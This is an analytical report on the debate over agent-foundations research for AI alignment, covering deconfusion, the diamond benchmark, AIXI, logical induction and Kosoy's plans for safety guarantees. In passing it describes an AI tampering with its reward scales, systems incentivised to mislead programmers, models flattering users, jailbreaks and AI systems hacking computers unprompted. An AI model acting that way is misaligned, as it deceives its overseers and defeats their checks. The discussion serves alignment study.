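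Manheim's standard seems better than Rice's because it gives theorists something to work on, the size of their error. But it does not justify MIRI's programme, since nobody yet knows how large that error is when a theory of ideal agents is applied to a trained network. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022), which developed Rice's post into a paper, keeps his definition but allows that theories can be more or less precise. It also quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky's remark that all non-trivial abstractions are "leaky" to some degree, so that details of the lower layer sometimes show through.

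### Whether a theory of embedded agents could be exact enough

Filan disputed Shah's claim that a theory of rationality will always be too inexact to build on. He was unsure about the theories MIRI would produce, but thought mathematical theories of embedded agents could be exact enough, especially if they came with error bars. He said his reasons were basically Kosoy's.

Kosoy expects a general theory to be simpler than a description of any particular case. No simple equation gives the coastline of Africa, but physics can give a fairly simple account of what shapes continents can take. Similarly, the human brain is one rather arbitrary point in the space of possible minds, so its messiness does not show that a theory of all possible minds must be messy. Kosoy also thinks that the theory people need depends on the danger they face. An aircraft designer who fears that a wing will break needs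 mechanics, and one who fears lightning needs electromagnetism. She argues that the danger from AI comes from Goodhart's law, which affects optimisers of every kind, so people will need the most general theory of rationality to deal with it.

She does not expect such a theory to predict behaviour in detail, because predicting an agent accurately in effect requires running it. She compares it to complexity theory, which rarely gives a programmer the best way to solve a problem but can show that a fast method is unlikely to exist.

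Kosoy makes a good case that a fairly simple theory of possible minds exists. It is less clear that the theory would be exact about a mind someone has just trained, just as a geologist who knows what continents are possible still has to survey Africa. Similarly, Shah said he would be surprised if theories of embedded agents had error bounds narrow enough to be useful, because theories of deep learning at the time gave no tight bounds for deep learning's main successes.

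Shah worried mainly about machine learning, and Filan agreed that deep learning lacked a good theory. Shah's argument therefore depends partly on how deep learning theory progresses. If researchers develop the first-principles "mechanics" of learning that some of them predicted in 2026, they will have a much firmer layer between a theory of rationality and a finished system.

Oldenburg and colleagues describe a broader version of this disagreement. "Realists" about intelligence think it is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have in different degrees. "Pluralists" think there are many capacities, each tied to its own surroundings. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has walked, which works on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. A realist would see the ant and a human hiker as finding approximate solutions to the same route-planning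 problem. A pluralist would reply that the problem is the same only as an outside observer describes it. Oldenburg and colleagues argue that the two camps interpret the same experimental results in opposite ways, so more data may not settle the disagreement. If the pluralists are right, theorists could still describe particular agents exactly, but no single theory would describe all agents exactly.

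### Abstraction and indirection

Rice noticed that Shah had used "levels" in two senses. Levels of abstraction are layers like Python and machine code, each built out of the one beneath. Levels of indirection are steps between a theory and the system it is meant to help with. In this debate, they run from HRAD to machine learning to advanced AI. The hope is that a theory of rationality will change how researchers do machine learning and that this will make advanced systems safer, but nobody builds machine learning out of the theory. Shah admitted that levels of indirection are not exactly layers of abstraction but thought the same principle applied.

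Filan gave an example, which he called unrealistic, of a theory with levels of abstraction above and below it. A theorist starts from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. She uses it to develop a theory of decisions, and uses that theory to show that several agents will behave well together. These are the two levels above logical induction. Running the agents also requires levels below it: a machine-learning algorithm that approximates logical induction, the numerical software that the algorithm depends on, and the hardware that the software depends on. Filan thought that MIRI's theories typically had more levels below them than above, and that most of the lower levels caused no trouble, with machine learning as the exception.

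Indirection may be more forgiving of errors than abstraction. If a logic gate fails and nothing corrects the error, the program running on it gets the wrong number. A machine-learning researcher who tries an idea from a theory of rationality can notice that it works badly and drop it. But researchers can also misunderstand the idea or never hear of it, so each step from theory to practice adds risk. Rice and Manheim treat every such step as an extra assumption that has to be true for the research to do any good.

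Rice suggests on a wiki page that Shah may also need the premise that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to AI systems built without it. This would be a serious objection even if Shah were wrong about everything else, since a theorist could succeed completely and still be unable to say anything exact about the networks that companies train. Rice also guesses that Demski would deny that the theory has to be imprecise, while Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI would be more likely to deny that an imprecise theory is of little use.

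### Three aims for a theory of agents

How precise a theory must be depends on what people hope to do with it. Rice found that the defenders of HRAD had been ambiguous about this, and he described three possible aims.

One aim is to become less confused about things like counterfactual reasoning, which is reasoning about what would happen if an agent did something that it will not do. Researchers can achieve this without a precise or even a finished theory, as long as they understand the subject much better than before and can therefore recognise and avoid more mistakes. Shah objected that imprecise ideas are too far from real systems to help much. Ngo shared the aim but doubted that precise technical work was the way to reach an imprecise theory. He wanted researchers to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

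A more ambitious aim is to build an agent from the ground up. Yudkowsky once said, of AI in general, that this would take enough mastery to build a working rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". The theory would have to be precise, because its users would build every layer of the agent on it and need to be confident the result was aligned. But it would have to cover only the systems they chose to build. Critics can deny that such a precise theory exists, or argue, as Daniel Dewey did in a review of the programme, that even a precise theory might take too much computation to use. Shah likewise said that if MIRI hoped to avoid machine learning altogether, he would ask when its theory would include computational complexity.

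The last aim is to predict roughly how any agent will behave, including one that somebody else trained by methods nobody understands. Rice explains the difference using the symbols of logic. Let P(x) mean that we can understand and predict how the system x will act. People who want to build an agent from the ground up need

∃x P(x),

that is, at least one system for which P holds. People who want to predict arbitrary agents need

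∀x P(x),

which means that P holds for every system. The predictions can be rough, but the theory must be precise enough to give them for any design at all. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, works towards this aim and expects it to be achievable. According to Rice and Manheim, he compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the laws governing single particles but without which physicists could predict little of interest.

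Commenting on Rice's post, Kosoy called the aim too ambitious. She cited Rice's theorem, a computer science result by a different Rice, which shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. She thought a theorist would at least have to put some constraints on the agent's design. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that people could have such a theory in the critical period when advanced AI is new. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had defended prediction as the purpose of the work.

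Showing that no theory can predict arbitrary agents does not show that nobody can build one agent from the ground up, or that theory cannot make researchers less confused. On Rice's analysis, the defenders of HRAD need only one of these three routes to work, provided that safety research on machine learning is unpromising. Their opponents have to show either that all three fail or that the research on machine learning is promising. The defenders have the harder task in another respect, because they claim that HRAD should be the top priority. Rice and Manheim also list a weaker claim, that the research has some incidental use for safety. That is easier to defend but gives no reason to put HRAD ahead of other work.

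### Imprecise concepts about existing systems

Shah was optimistic about conceptual work on the safety of machine learning, even though it is no more exact than MIRI's theories, because it deals directly with existing systems and so may need only one imprecise layer. For example, a researcher with a rough idea of how a model might learn to flatter its users can look for flattery in the model she has. If some details of the idea are wrong, she will probably find out before anyone builds more layers on it.

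Shah extends the same tolerance to some of MIRI's own work. People used to dismiss the danger of advanced AI by saying that "we could just unplug" it, and he thinks it was important to clear up that confusion. Doing so is useful without further theory because the remark is about the safety of AI itself. For the same reason, he was more hopeful about Kosoy's three plans for theoretical safety research, which all concern the system that people will eventually build.

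Shah thought people could have discovered antibiotic resistance without understanding evolution, but he conceded that it would have taken longer and more people would have died. An imprecise theory is therefore more valuable when people can learn less from trial and error, especially if they have to get everything right the first time, but they will also have fewer chances to find out where it is wrong. If AI systems became dangerous suddenly, developers could collect less evidence beforehand and the case for studying machine learning directly would be weaker, although Shah said that even this would not convince him that MIRI's strategy was right.

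### The dispute since 2025

In August 2025, the argument over whether theorists of agency need experiments started again. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) wrote that he could hardly see how experiments would be relevant to his work, because powerful agents do not exist yet. He thought the field had enough information about agents but lacked an understanding of it. He compared his work to the theory of computation, much of which people could work out without experiments once they had the idea of a computing machine.

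An anonymous commenter on the post objected that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like, and that anyone can run cheap experiments on the models. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems, which are likely to be at least as messy. The commenter also thought computation might be a rare exception among intuitive ideas in having such a neat mathematical theory, because we hear about the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did.

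Another commenter, aysja, replied that many fundamental concepts came from philosophical and mathematical thinking, including Einstein's relativity, information theory and Turing machines. Most experiments are forgotten too, but nobody concludes that experiments are useless. The critic answered that scientists accepted and refined such theories only after comparing them with observations. Both seem right, but about different stages of the work. A theorist may well find a good concept without an experiment, but she can't learn how large its error is without one, and according to Manheim, people need to know that before they build on the concept. Altair told another commenter, Nate Showell, that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell said he would like to see those predictions.

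In 2018 Ngo cited the messiness of real minds as a reason to doubt that an exact theory was possible. He now endorses something very close to the rationality realism he once criticised, and he thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. If he is right, researchers could test a theory of agency on companies and governments, which they can observe now, before relying on it for AI systems that nobody has built.

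## How to tell whether a theory has improved understanding

Becoming less confused is the least demanding of the aims that Issa Rice found for a theory of agents, but it is also the hardest to check, because people can feel that they understand a subject when they do not. MIRI, which put this aim at the centre of its work, calls it deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update: our new research directions*, informally defines the term as enabling people to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

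His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The result appears to be 8 = 0, and he thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused about it. Georg Cantor later supplied better concepts. For Cantor, two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. Suppose we add eight new objects to the endless list 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair the new objects with the numbers 0 to 7, and each old number n with n + 8, so the size has not changed. But when we subtract, the result depends on which members we remove. Removing every number from 8 upwards leaves eight numbers, while removing all the numbers leaves none. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single answer, so subtracting infinity from both sides was a mistake.

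### Signs of less confusion

An outsider can check that Cantor's concepts helped. The paradox is gone, and anyone can see which step caused it. Cantor also replaced a vague question about the size of infinity with a precise one about pairing. People can learn the concepts without being as clever as Cantor, which matters a great deal to Soares. He gives the example of the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism but could not put his intuitions into mathematics. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few lines of mathematics that other physicists could use.

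Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue published by MIRI, adds that researchers need a language exact enough for them to correct each other. If one person claims a design will do one thing in a certain scenario, another should be able to show it will do something else. A designer with a vague plan can answer every objection with "Oh, my rocket won't do that", and nobody can prove him wrong.

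Besides an exact shared language, we need some reason to think that the new concepts apply to whatever confused us in the first place. Two astrologers can calculate the same horoscope and find errors in each other's arithmetic without learning anything about their client's future. Cantor's concepts meet this requirement because they explain the original paradox.

Some confusions about AI have cleared up in a similar way. Soares recalls an argument from about 1998 that no machine could be dangerously smarter than humans because humans are Turing-complete, meaning that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation a machine can. The mistake is easy to find once we separate what a system can compute from how fast it computes. A person doing one step a second would need almost 32 years to follow what a processor running a billion steps a second does in one second.

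It is harder to tell whether anyone has become less confused about how to align an AI system. Soares admitted that MIRI's evidence in 2018 was mostly abstract arguments, only weakly supported by demonstrations of what the new understanding let people do. He also complained that a clarified idea usually sounds obvious once stated, so researchers get little credit for it. He is probably right, but this also makes a real clarification hard to distinguish from a restatement of what everyone knew. It helps if researchers name in advance a problem that their present concepts cannot handle.

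### The diamond benchmark

Soares described such a problem in a 2015 post for MIRI. He asked whether people with plenty of money, an automated factory and an internet-connected computer of almost unlimited power could program the computer to reliably achieve a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible. He thought that if they could, a large share of alignment research would be complete. MIRI chose many of its problems in this way. *MIRI's Approach* asks what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". It then keeps the problems that mathematicians can make progress on now and that few other people are working on.

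The benchmark is much better at showing ignorance than progress. If nobody can program even an unlimited computer to make diamond, it is hard to believe that anyone could direct a real system at a more complicated goal. Yudkowsky makes this argument in his dialogue, where failing to put an imaginary cannonball into orbit is alarming because anyone who could really reach the Moon would find it easy. But Soares needs several further premises to conclude that solving the diamond problem would complete a large share of the work.

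He needs to assume that most of the difficulty lies in aiming a system at any goal at all. He chose diamond because chemists can define it in a sentence, which nobody can do for human welfare. In his analogy, learning to steer rockets confidently in some direction is harder than going on to reach a particular place on the Moon. A critic might reply that vague human goals could be easier to aim at, because people can correct a system that pursues them. Daniel Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who compares the right interpretation of human preferences to a point surrounded by a huge crater of good enough ones. Christiano expects a system that starts anywhere in the crater to improve, because it will ask its user what to do and will not manipulate him. A system that pursues only diamond has no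 such reason to accept correction.

Soares must also assume that unlimited computing power removes only incidental difficulties. This is true of chess, where a programmer with an unlimited computer could write a perfect program in a page by having it try every continuation to the end of the game. The only remaining problem would be making the program fast enough for a real computer. In alignment, extra computing power may also create difficulties. A system that searches through every possible plan will find the ones that exploit a flaw in its goal, while a weaker system might never find them. A defender can answer that solving a stricter benchmark would be more impressive, but the benchmark may then be much stricter than developers need.

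The remaining premise is that the insight carries over to real systems. It did in chess, where ordinary programs approximate the full search by looking some moves ahead and estimating the rest. Recognising cats is a less encouraging example. A computer with unlimited power could try every possible program and keep the shortest one that correctly labels a million photographs, but knowing this helps us very little to understand how a real neural network recognises a cat or when it will fail.

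### AIXI and the diamonds

AIXI, Hutter's formal ideal agent, looks like a ready-made solution to the diamond problem. At each step it receives an observation and a number called a reward. It considers every computer program q that could have produced everything it has seen so far, and in simplified form it gives a plan π the score

Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(q, π).

Here ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward that plan π would bring if q described the true world. AIXI follows the plan with the highest score. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so AIXI strongly favors simple explanations. Nobody could ever run AIXI, because the sum covers infinitely many programs, but the formula defines exactly what it would do.

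Suppose a developer connects AIXI to the factory and sets its reward equal to the reading on the scales that weigh the finished diamonds. AIXI will make diamonds as long as that is the best way to raise the reading. Once it knows enough about the scales, it can get a higher reward by tampering with them. This is not a malfunction, because the formula includes reward but not diamonds.

The developer might therefore drop the reward and tell the agent to maximise the amount of diamond in the world, as its own model describes it. But AIXI's models are arbitrary programs, with no label on the part that stands for diamond. Suppose she starts the agent with a model in which atoms are the smallest things, and defines diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others in a certain pattern. The agent then discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles, and later that quantum fields describe those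 particles better. Carbon atoms are no longer basic objects in its best model, so its goal refers to something the model doesn't contain. Chemists went through the same change and still knew what a diamond was, but nobody has turned what they did into a rule that would work for any change of model. A bad rule might make the agent count simulated diamonds, or conclude that diamonds do not exist. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) calls this an "ontological crisis", and lists it among the central problems of modelling a world that has no sharp boundary with the agent.

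AIXI is also not part of the world it models, so it cannot represent its own computer as a possible source of carbon. It could feed that computer into the factory without expecting this to affect its later decisions. *Embedded Agency* describes the more general problem that a real agent is made of parts that somebody can modify and that may work against each other.

AIXI fails the benchmark, but studying the failure has made people less confused about the problem. The question "Can we aim a machine at diamond?" has become several more precise questions about tampering with rewards, translating a goal from one model into another, and agents that are part of their world. All of these questions remain even with unlimited computing power, which partly supports Soares. Other difficulties may come from the idealisation itself. Dewey's list of MIRI's topics includes the danger that the agent will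 take seriously, as an explanation of its observations, the idea that other intelligent beings are simulating it. An agent that considers every program has to face this possibility, but it is less clear that a trained neural network does.

### Logical induction

MIRI got further with logical uncertainty, the problem of how to reason about mathematics without being logically omniscient. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists it alongside realistic world-models, decision theory and "Vingean reflection" (reasoning about agents more capable than oneself). Ordinary probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1, so it can't represent a mathematician's belief that a conjecture is probably true.

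In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published the theory of logical induction, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if false. A reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 60% must buy or sell shares at 60 cents. Informally, its probabilities are good if no trader who can compute her trades quickly can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

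For example, suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of a simple form at 60 cents, though each is later proved. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and then buy another. She gains 40 cents each time, forever, and never risks more than 60 cents. A reasoner that meets the criterion cannot allow this, so it has to raise its prices for statements of that form.

To state the criterion exactly, let Dₙ be the finite set of statements that a theorem-proving program has established by day n. A world W is "plausible" on day n if it assigns true or false to every statement in a way that is logically consistent with Dₙ, using only the logic of words like "and", "or" and "not". Let Vₙ(W) be what the trader's cash and shares are worth on day n if W is the true world. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set

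{ Vₙ(W) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if it cannot be exploited by any trader whose strategy for day n can be computed in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The definition also requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot make her switch suddenly from buying to selling.

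Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can satisfy this criterion for any such theorem-prover. Their program combines more and more traders into a single firm and gives each a limited budget. Every day it finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever plausible world is the true one. Such prices must exist because the firm's orders change continuously with the prices. The permitted gain halves each day, so the firm's total profit never exceeds one dollar. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would too, so no trader can.

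Many other results follow from the criterion. The probability of each statement approaches a limit, and these limits obey the ordinary laws of probability. If someone can quickly generate a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them probabilities close to 1, often long before anyone has proved them. The reasoner can also handle a version of the liar paradox in which the statement for day n is "the reasoner gives this statement a probability below 50% on day n." The statement is true if the reasoner gives it a probability below 50% that day and false otherwise. The reasoner's probabilities for these statements approach 50%, and no quick trader can profit from knowing which side of 50% they fall on.

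Logical induction therefore passes the tests for deconfusion quite well. It makes a vague question precise, deals with a paradox and gives other researchers a definition to build on or attack. Soares said it offers at least a clue about why mathematicians say "probably" when they reason informally. He was less excited by the particular theorems than by the fact that, a few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts.

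The theory has been of much less use to engineers. The program is far too slow to run, and the main theorems describe what happens eventually but give no useful limit on how long it takes. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and said they were not supposed to, because its purpose was deconfusion. In this report's earlier terms, the theory was adequate for a conceptual purpose, but MIRI had not shown that it was adequate for any engineering purpose.

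### True names

Logical induction sets a demanding standard because it has to hold up against every quick trader, including ones nobody has thought of. John Wentworth wants researchers to judge definitions in a similar way. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he explains why some people in the field think they must first answer questions like what it means for a part of the world to "do optimisation". He is looking for the "true name" of a thing, his term for a mathematical definition that still picks out what we meant even when somebody optimises very hard against it.

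Wentworth illustrates the idea with information that leaks from a device. An engineer might try to protect a secret signal by making sure it is uncorrelated with the radio noise the device gives off. Suppose the signal X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the noise Y equals X². X and XY, which equals X³, both average 0, so the correlation is zero. But an eavesdropper who measures Y = 0 knows X is 0, and one who measures Y = 1 knows it is not. Zero correlation is therefore the wrong definition of a protected signal, even though it is exact.

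Mutual information, a measure that Claude Shannon introduced, does better. Its formula is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum covers every pair of values and p gives their probabilities. In this example it comes to about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits that the signal contains, so it reveals the leak. It also withstands a clever opponent. Whatever the eavesdropper does with the noise amounts to calculating some function f(Y), and a standard theorem shows that I(X; f(Y)) can never be greater than I(X; Y). If the mutual information is zero, no method of analysing the noise will work, however much computing power the eavesdropper has. She may still find another source, such as the device's electricity use, because the guarantee covers only the channel that the engineer measured.

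One commenter objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero, and that in practice it never will be. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation and not of approximation. Suppose that a proxy û is always within ε of the true value u. Let a be the option that maximises û and b the option that maximises u. Then

u(a) ≥ û(a) − ε ≥ û(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

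If a proxy is never off by more than ε, optimising it loses at most 2ε, however strong the optimisation. Proxies cause trouble when they are accurate where people have tested them but badly wrong elsewhere, because strong optimisation tends to lead to untested cases. A rater's approval of a chatbot's answers is probably such a proxy. It may track honesty well on questions the rater understands and poorly on others.

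This test works well for a definition that somebody already has, but it is harder to apply to the concepts that matter most in alignment. We can tell that correlation is the wrong definition because the eavesdropper ends up with the secret. If a proposed definition of human values were wrong in some unfamiliar situation, people might disagree about whether it had failed. A definition may also rest on other undefined terms. For example, someone looking for the true name of a goal soon needs the true names of an agent and a model of the world. The search can also produce a correct definition of something that nobody can measure in a trained network.

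### Dewey's review

Dewey ran the technical AI safety work of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, and had to decide how much funding this research deserved. He shared MIRI's reasons for finding theories like AIXI unsatisfying, and he agreed that we should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless some description of what it was doing gave us confidence in it. But he doubted that MIRI's programme would produce that description.

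His main objection was that he knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design a system that avoided the problem. AIXI came closest to what MIRI wanted. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but it did not seem applicable to any real system. If the approach was going to help with advanced systems, he expected some early results to help with existing ones, especially if the two turned out to be similar. He also feared that engineers would have to approximate the theory to use it, and would lose most of its good properties in doing so.

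Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found parts of the work novel and impressive, but the reviews gave Dewey's team the impression that it had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other technical research. Dewey knew that a lack of support from experts can mislead. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, even though few philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously had convinced him that it was good, and he had no similar endorsement of MIRI's other work.

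Dewey thought that if the programme matured and little other alignment research took place, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems in time. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other methods to provide much of the same help, above all training systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of. He was still keen to support some of the work, since few others would fund it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

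Soares replied in the comments that he did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs. He thought a serious flaw would usually not lead to catastrophe, because the system would not work or would be so obviously misaligned that its developers would not release it. He was worried about small early mistakes that make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the length at the beginning, which still causes security holes. He expected that developers would have to rely on guesswork if they waited until late in a project to work out how to direct a system's thinking at the right problem.

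He agreed that AIXI had had little influence, but said this was because it mostly combines ideas the field was already using. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories show researchers which tools to use. Bayesian arguments help justify methods in machine learning, and he thought a good theory of logical uncertainty could do the same.

This reply answers the suggestion that basic theory never helps with AI, but it does not supply the example Dewey asked for. Shannon and Bayes succeeded, but many other theorists did not, and we want to know whether logical induction will prove as useful as Shannon's and Bayes's work. Dewey was also puzzled that Soares said MIRI often focuses on kinds of failure that are easy to foresee, yet denied that the work on logical uncertainty was aimed at any particular failure. A later comment from MIRI's side explained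 that understanding agents better should help with many failures at once, such as a system having an incentive to mislead its programmers. That is a reasonable hope, but it makes the research harder to judge, because no single failure would show that the research had not helped.

Some commenters thought Dewey was too kind to Christiano's approach. One suggested that it looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano accepted that his ideas had been discussed less, but said they were also more concrete and so easier to criticise. He added that most of the problems found in them would affect MIRI's approach too.

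### Secrecy and the end of the programme

In 2017 MIRI began a different line of research, in which it wrote software to test its intuitions and looked for an alternative to the way neural networks learn. It still wanted deconfusion, but in 2018 Soares announced that it would keep most results private by default. He thought some insights might be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, and these would be safe to publish. Others might be more like probability theory, which helped people invent modern machine learning, and publishing them could make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

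The argument for secrecy was sensible if the research was as powerful as MIRI hoped. But outsiders could no longer tell whether it was, because they could not try to learn the concepts, use them to correct each other or check whether the research had resolved a paradox. Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder for donors to judge the work.

MIRI reported at the end of 2020 that the new directions had largely failed, and Yudkowsky and Soares later knew of no other approach promising enough to become the organisation's focus. Since 2024 MIRI has mainly worked on policy and on warning the public. Others, including Richard Ngo, a former sceptic, still work on the foundations of agency.

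Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that funders made a serious mistake. He reports that in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, various university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. He accuses Dewey of deferring to the taste of researchers who did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. That description may be fair to the outside reviewers, but Dewey wrote that he relied most on his technical advisers and that they did understand the importance of alignment. According to a disclosure that Ngo quotes, Open Philanthropy's advisers at the time included Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were both at OpenAI. A more plausible complaint would be that they favoured a rival approach. Ngo's complaint is about whose opinion Dewey trusted, and it does not address Dewey's objection about the lack of useful results.

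In replies to Ngo's post, even people who like this research disagreed about its purpose. One commenter, whose work provided the main result of an early paper on how programs can cooperate, called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the AI systems companies are now developing. Another thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a simple theory. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject we don't understand looks just like one that really is messy.

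### Systems that follow instructions without a theory

Companies have built AI systems that follow instructions very well. A second post in Ngo's series describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, on people's ratings of its answers. The raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion adjustable weights to those from a model with 175 billion weights but without this training. Ngo concludes that AI has come much closer to general intelligence without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about what intelligence is.

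A modern chatbot can explain what a diamond is, why cubic zirconia is not one and how a factory might make more, although no programmer gave it a definition. A machine can therefore use a concept that people have not formalised. Dewey's 2017 forecast has also held up well. He wrote that learning from human examples and feedback suited the AI research of the time, and that he would be very surprised if it could not be applied to early advanced systems.

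But MIRI did not claim that building a capable system requires understanding. In 2018 Soares wrote that people do not need coherent concepts to reach general intelligence by trial and error, since evolution had done it without any. This worried him because evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. He therefore doubted that training a large system to pursue some goal would produce one that really pursues it.

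The diamond benchmark, which concerns what a system aims at, remains unsolved. A chatbot that can describe diamond may still have no stable aim of making it, or of doing what its user wants. It could follow everyday instructions because it has acquired the right goal, or because it has learned habits that produce the same behaviour until it becomes more capable or faces a new situation. We can't tell which explanation is right from ordinary use, even after a great many helpful conversations.

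Recent assessments are mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, including by following the written specifications of their behaviour more closely, but that this improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that some earlier worries do not apply to language models, and guesses that the field has done perhaps 10% to 20% of the work. Under Ngo's post, a commenter wrote that technical safety research had become surprisingly good. Ngo found this bizarre after a series of incidents in which AI systems had hacked other computers on their own. The commenter agreed that the incidents showed a problem with current systems, but still thought several lines of research were fruitful.

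A senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told Ngo that the best way to judge the company's progress was to use its model, Claude, and notice how aligned it was. This is a sensible way to judge a product, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in situations the user hasn't tried. Ngo hopes a theory of agency could help with those situations. Earlier researchers mostly wanted such a theory so they could build an aligned system from scratch, while he wants to apply it to neural networks that other people have trained without understanding them. That would require defining what it means for a trained network to have a goal, precisely enough that two researchers who examined the same network separately would find the same goal.

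## What a theory must guarantee before engineers can rely on it

Even if researchers agreed on which goal a trained network has, an engineer would still want to know how the network will behave. The best a theory could give her is a guarantee, which is a statement about the network's behaviour proved under listed assumptions.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist who now works on alignment, describes what engineers demand of equipment that has to work the first time, such as the guidance system of a nuclear missile. They know exactly what the device should do and in what conditions. They also have a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts. They compare test measurements with these predictions in detail, because a mismatch may reveal something the model leaves out. With a good enough model, a team can rely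 on a device in conditions it could not test. The physicist's colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere, and the component worked even though they could not try it out there first.

Nobody has a model of a large neural network that is nearly as good, and it is still unclear how much less an engineer could accept.

### Kosoy's three plans

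In a comment on riceissa's 2020 post, Vanessa Kosoy listed the guarantees that theoretical work might provide in order of strength, starting with the strongest, which are also the hardest to achieve.

Her Plan A consists of a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm and a proof that the algorithm meets the definition. If no proof is available, she would accept evidence as solid as that in cryptography. Cryptographers often prove that anyone who could break a code could also solve a certain mathematical problem. They have not proved that the problem is hard, but many clever people have tried to solve it for decades and failed. By contrast, nobody has yet built a language model that users cannot "jailbreak", or talk out of its safety rules.

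Plan B keeps the definition and the practical algorithm, but the proof is about a different algorithm that is too slow to use. Informal arguments and experiments then have to show that the practical algorithm is as well aligned as the impractical one. Kosoy's analogy is Q-learning, a way of learning by trial and error. The learner keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, which estimates the reward to come. When it takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and ends up in situation s′, it changes the number to

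Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here α sets how far the estimate moves, γ sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The estimates provably approach the correct values if the table is finite, the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, and α shrinks at a suitable rate. But a board with 40 squares, each empty, black or white, has 3⁴⁰ or about 10¹⁹ positions, far too many for a table. Deep Q-learning therefore uses a neural network to estimate the values, and in 2020 Kosoy knew of no proof that its estimates converge.

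The proof that Q-learning converges when its estimates are stored in a table does not extend to deep Q-learning, because changing one table entry leaves the others alone, while changing a network's weights alters its estimates for many situations at once. Engineers can still tell from the scores that deep Q-learning works well on many games, but someone who follows Plan B for alignment has no such score to check.

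Under Plan C, theorists would supply rigorous models of every way a system can fail and informal arguments that a particular algorithm avoids them all, but they would not have a provably aligned algorithm. Kosoy compares this to VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of rules is by the largest number of points the rules can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can do this for three points but never for four, so their VC dimension is three. If a set of rules is flexible enough to fit any data, a perfect fit is no evidence that the chosen rule will work on new data. People find VC dimension useful for reasoning about such mistakes even when they cannot calculate it for a practical system.

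Plan C seems the most attainable, but it depends heavily on the list including every failure. An engineer can check the argument about each failure on the list, but she has no comparable way to check that none are missing.

Kosoy thinks a sane civilisation would wait for Plan A before building general AI. In our actual civilisation, she would use the best plan that is ready when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. The strength of the guarantee would then depend on how fast the competitors move.

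### Why no guarantee can cover every program

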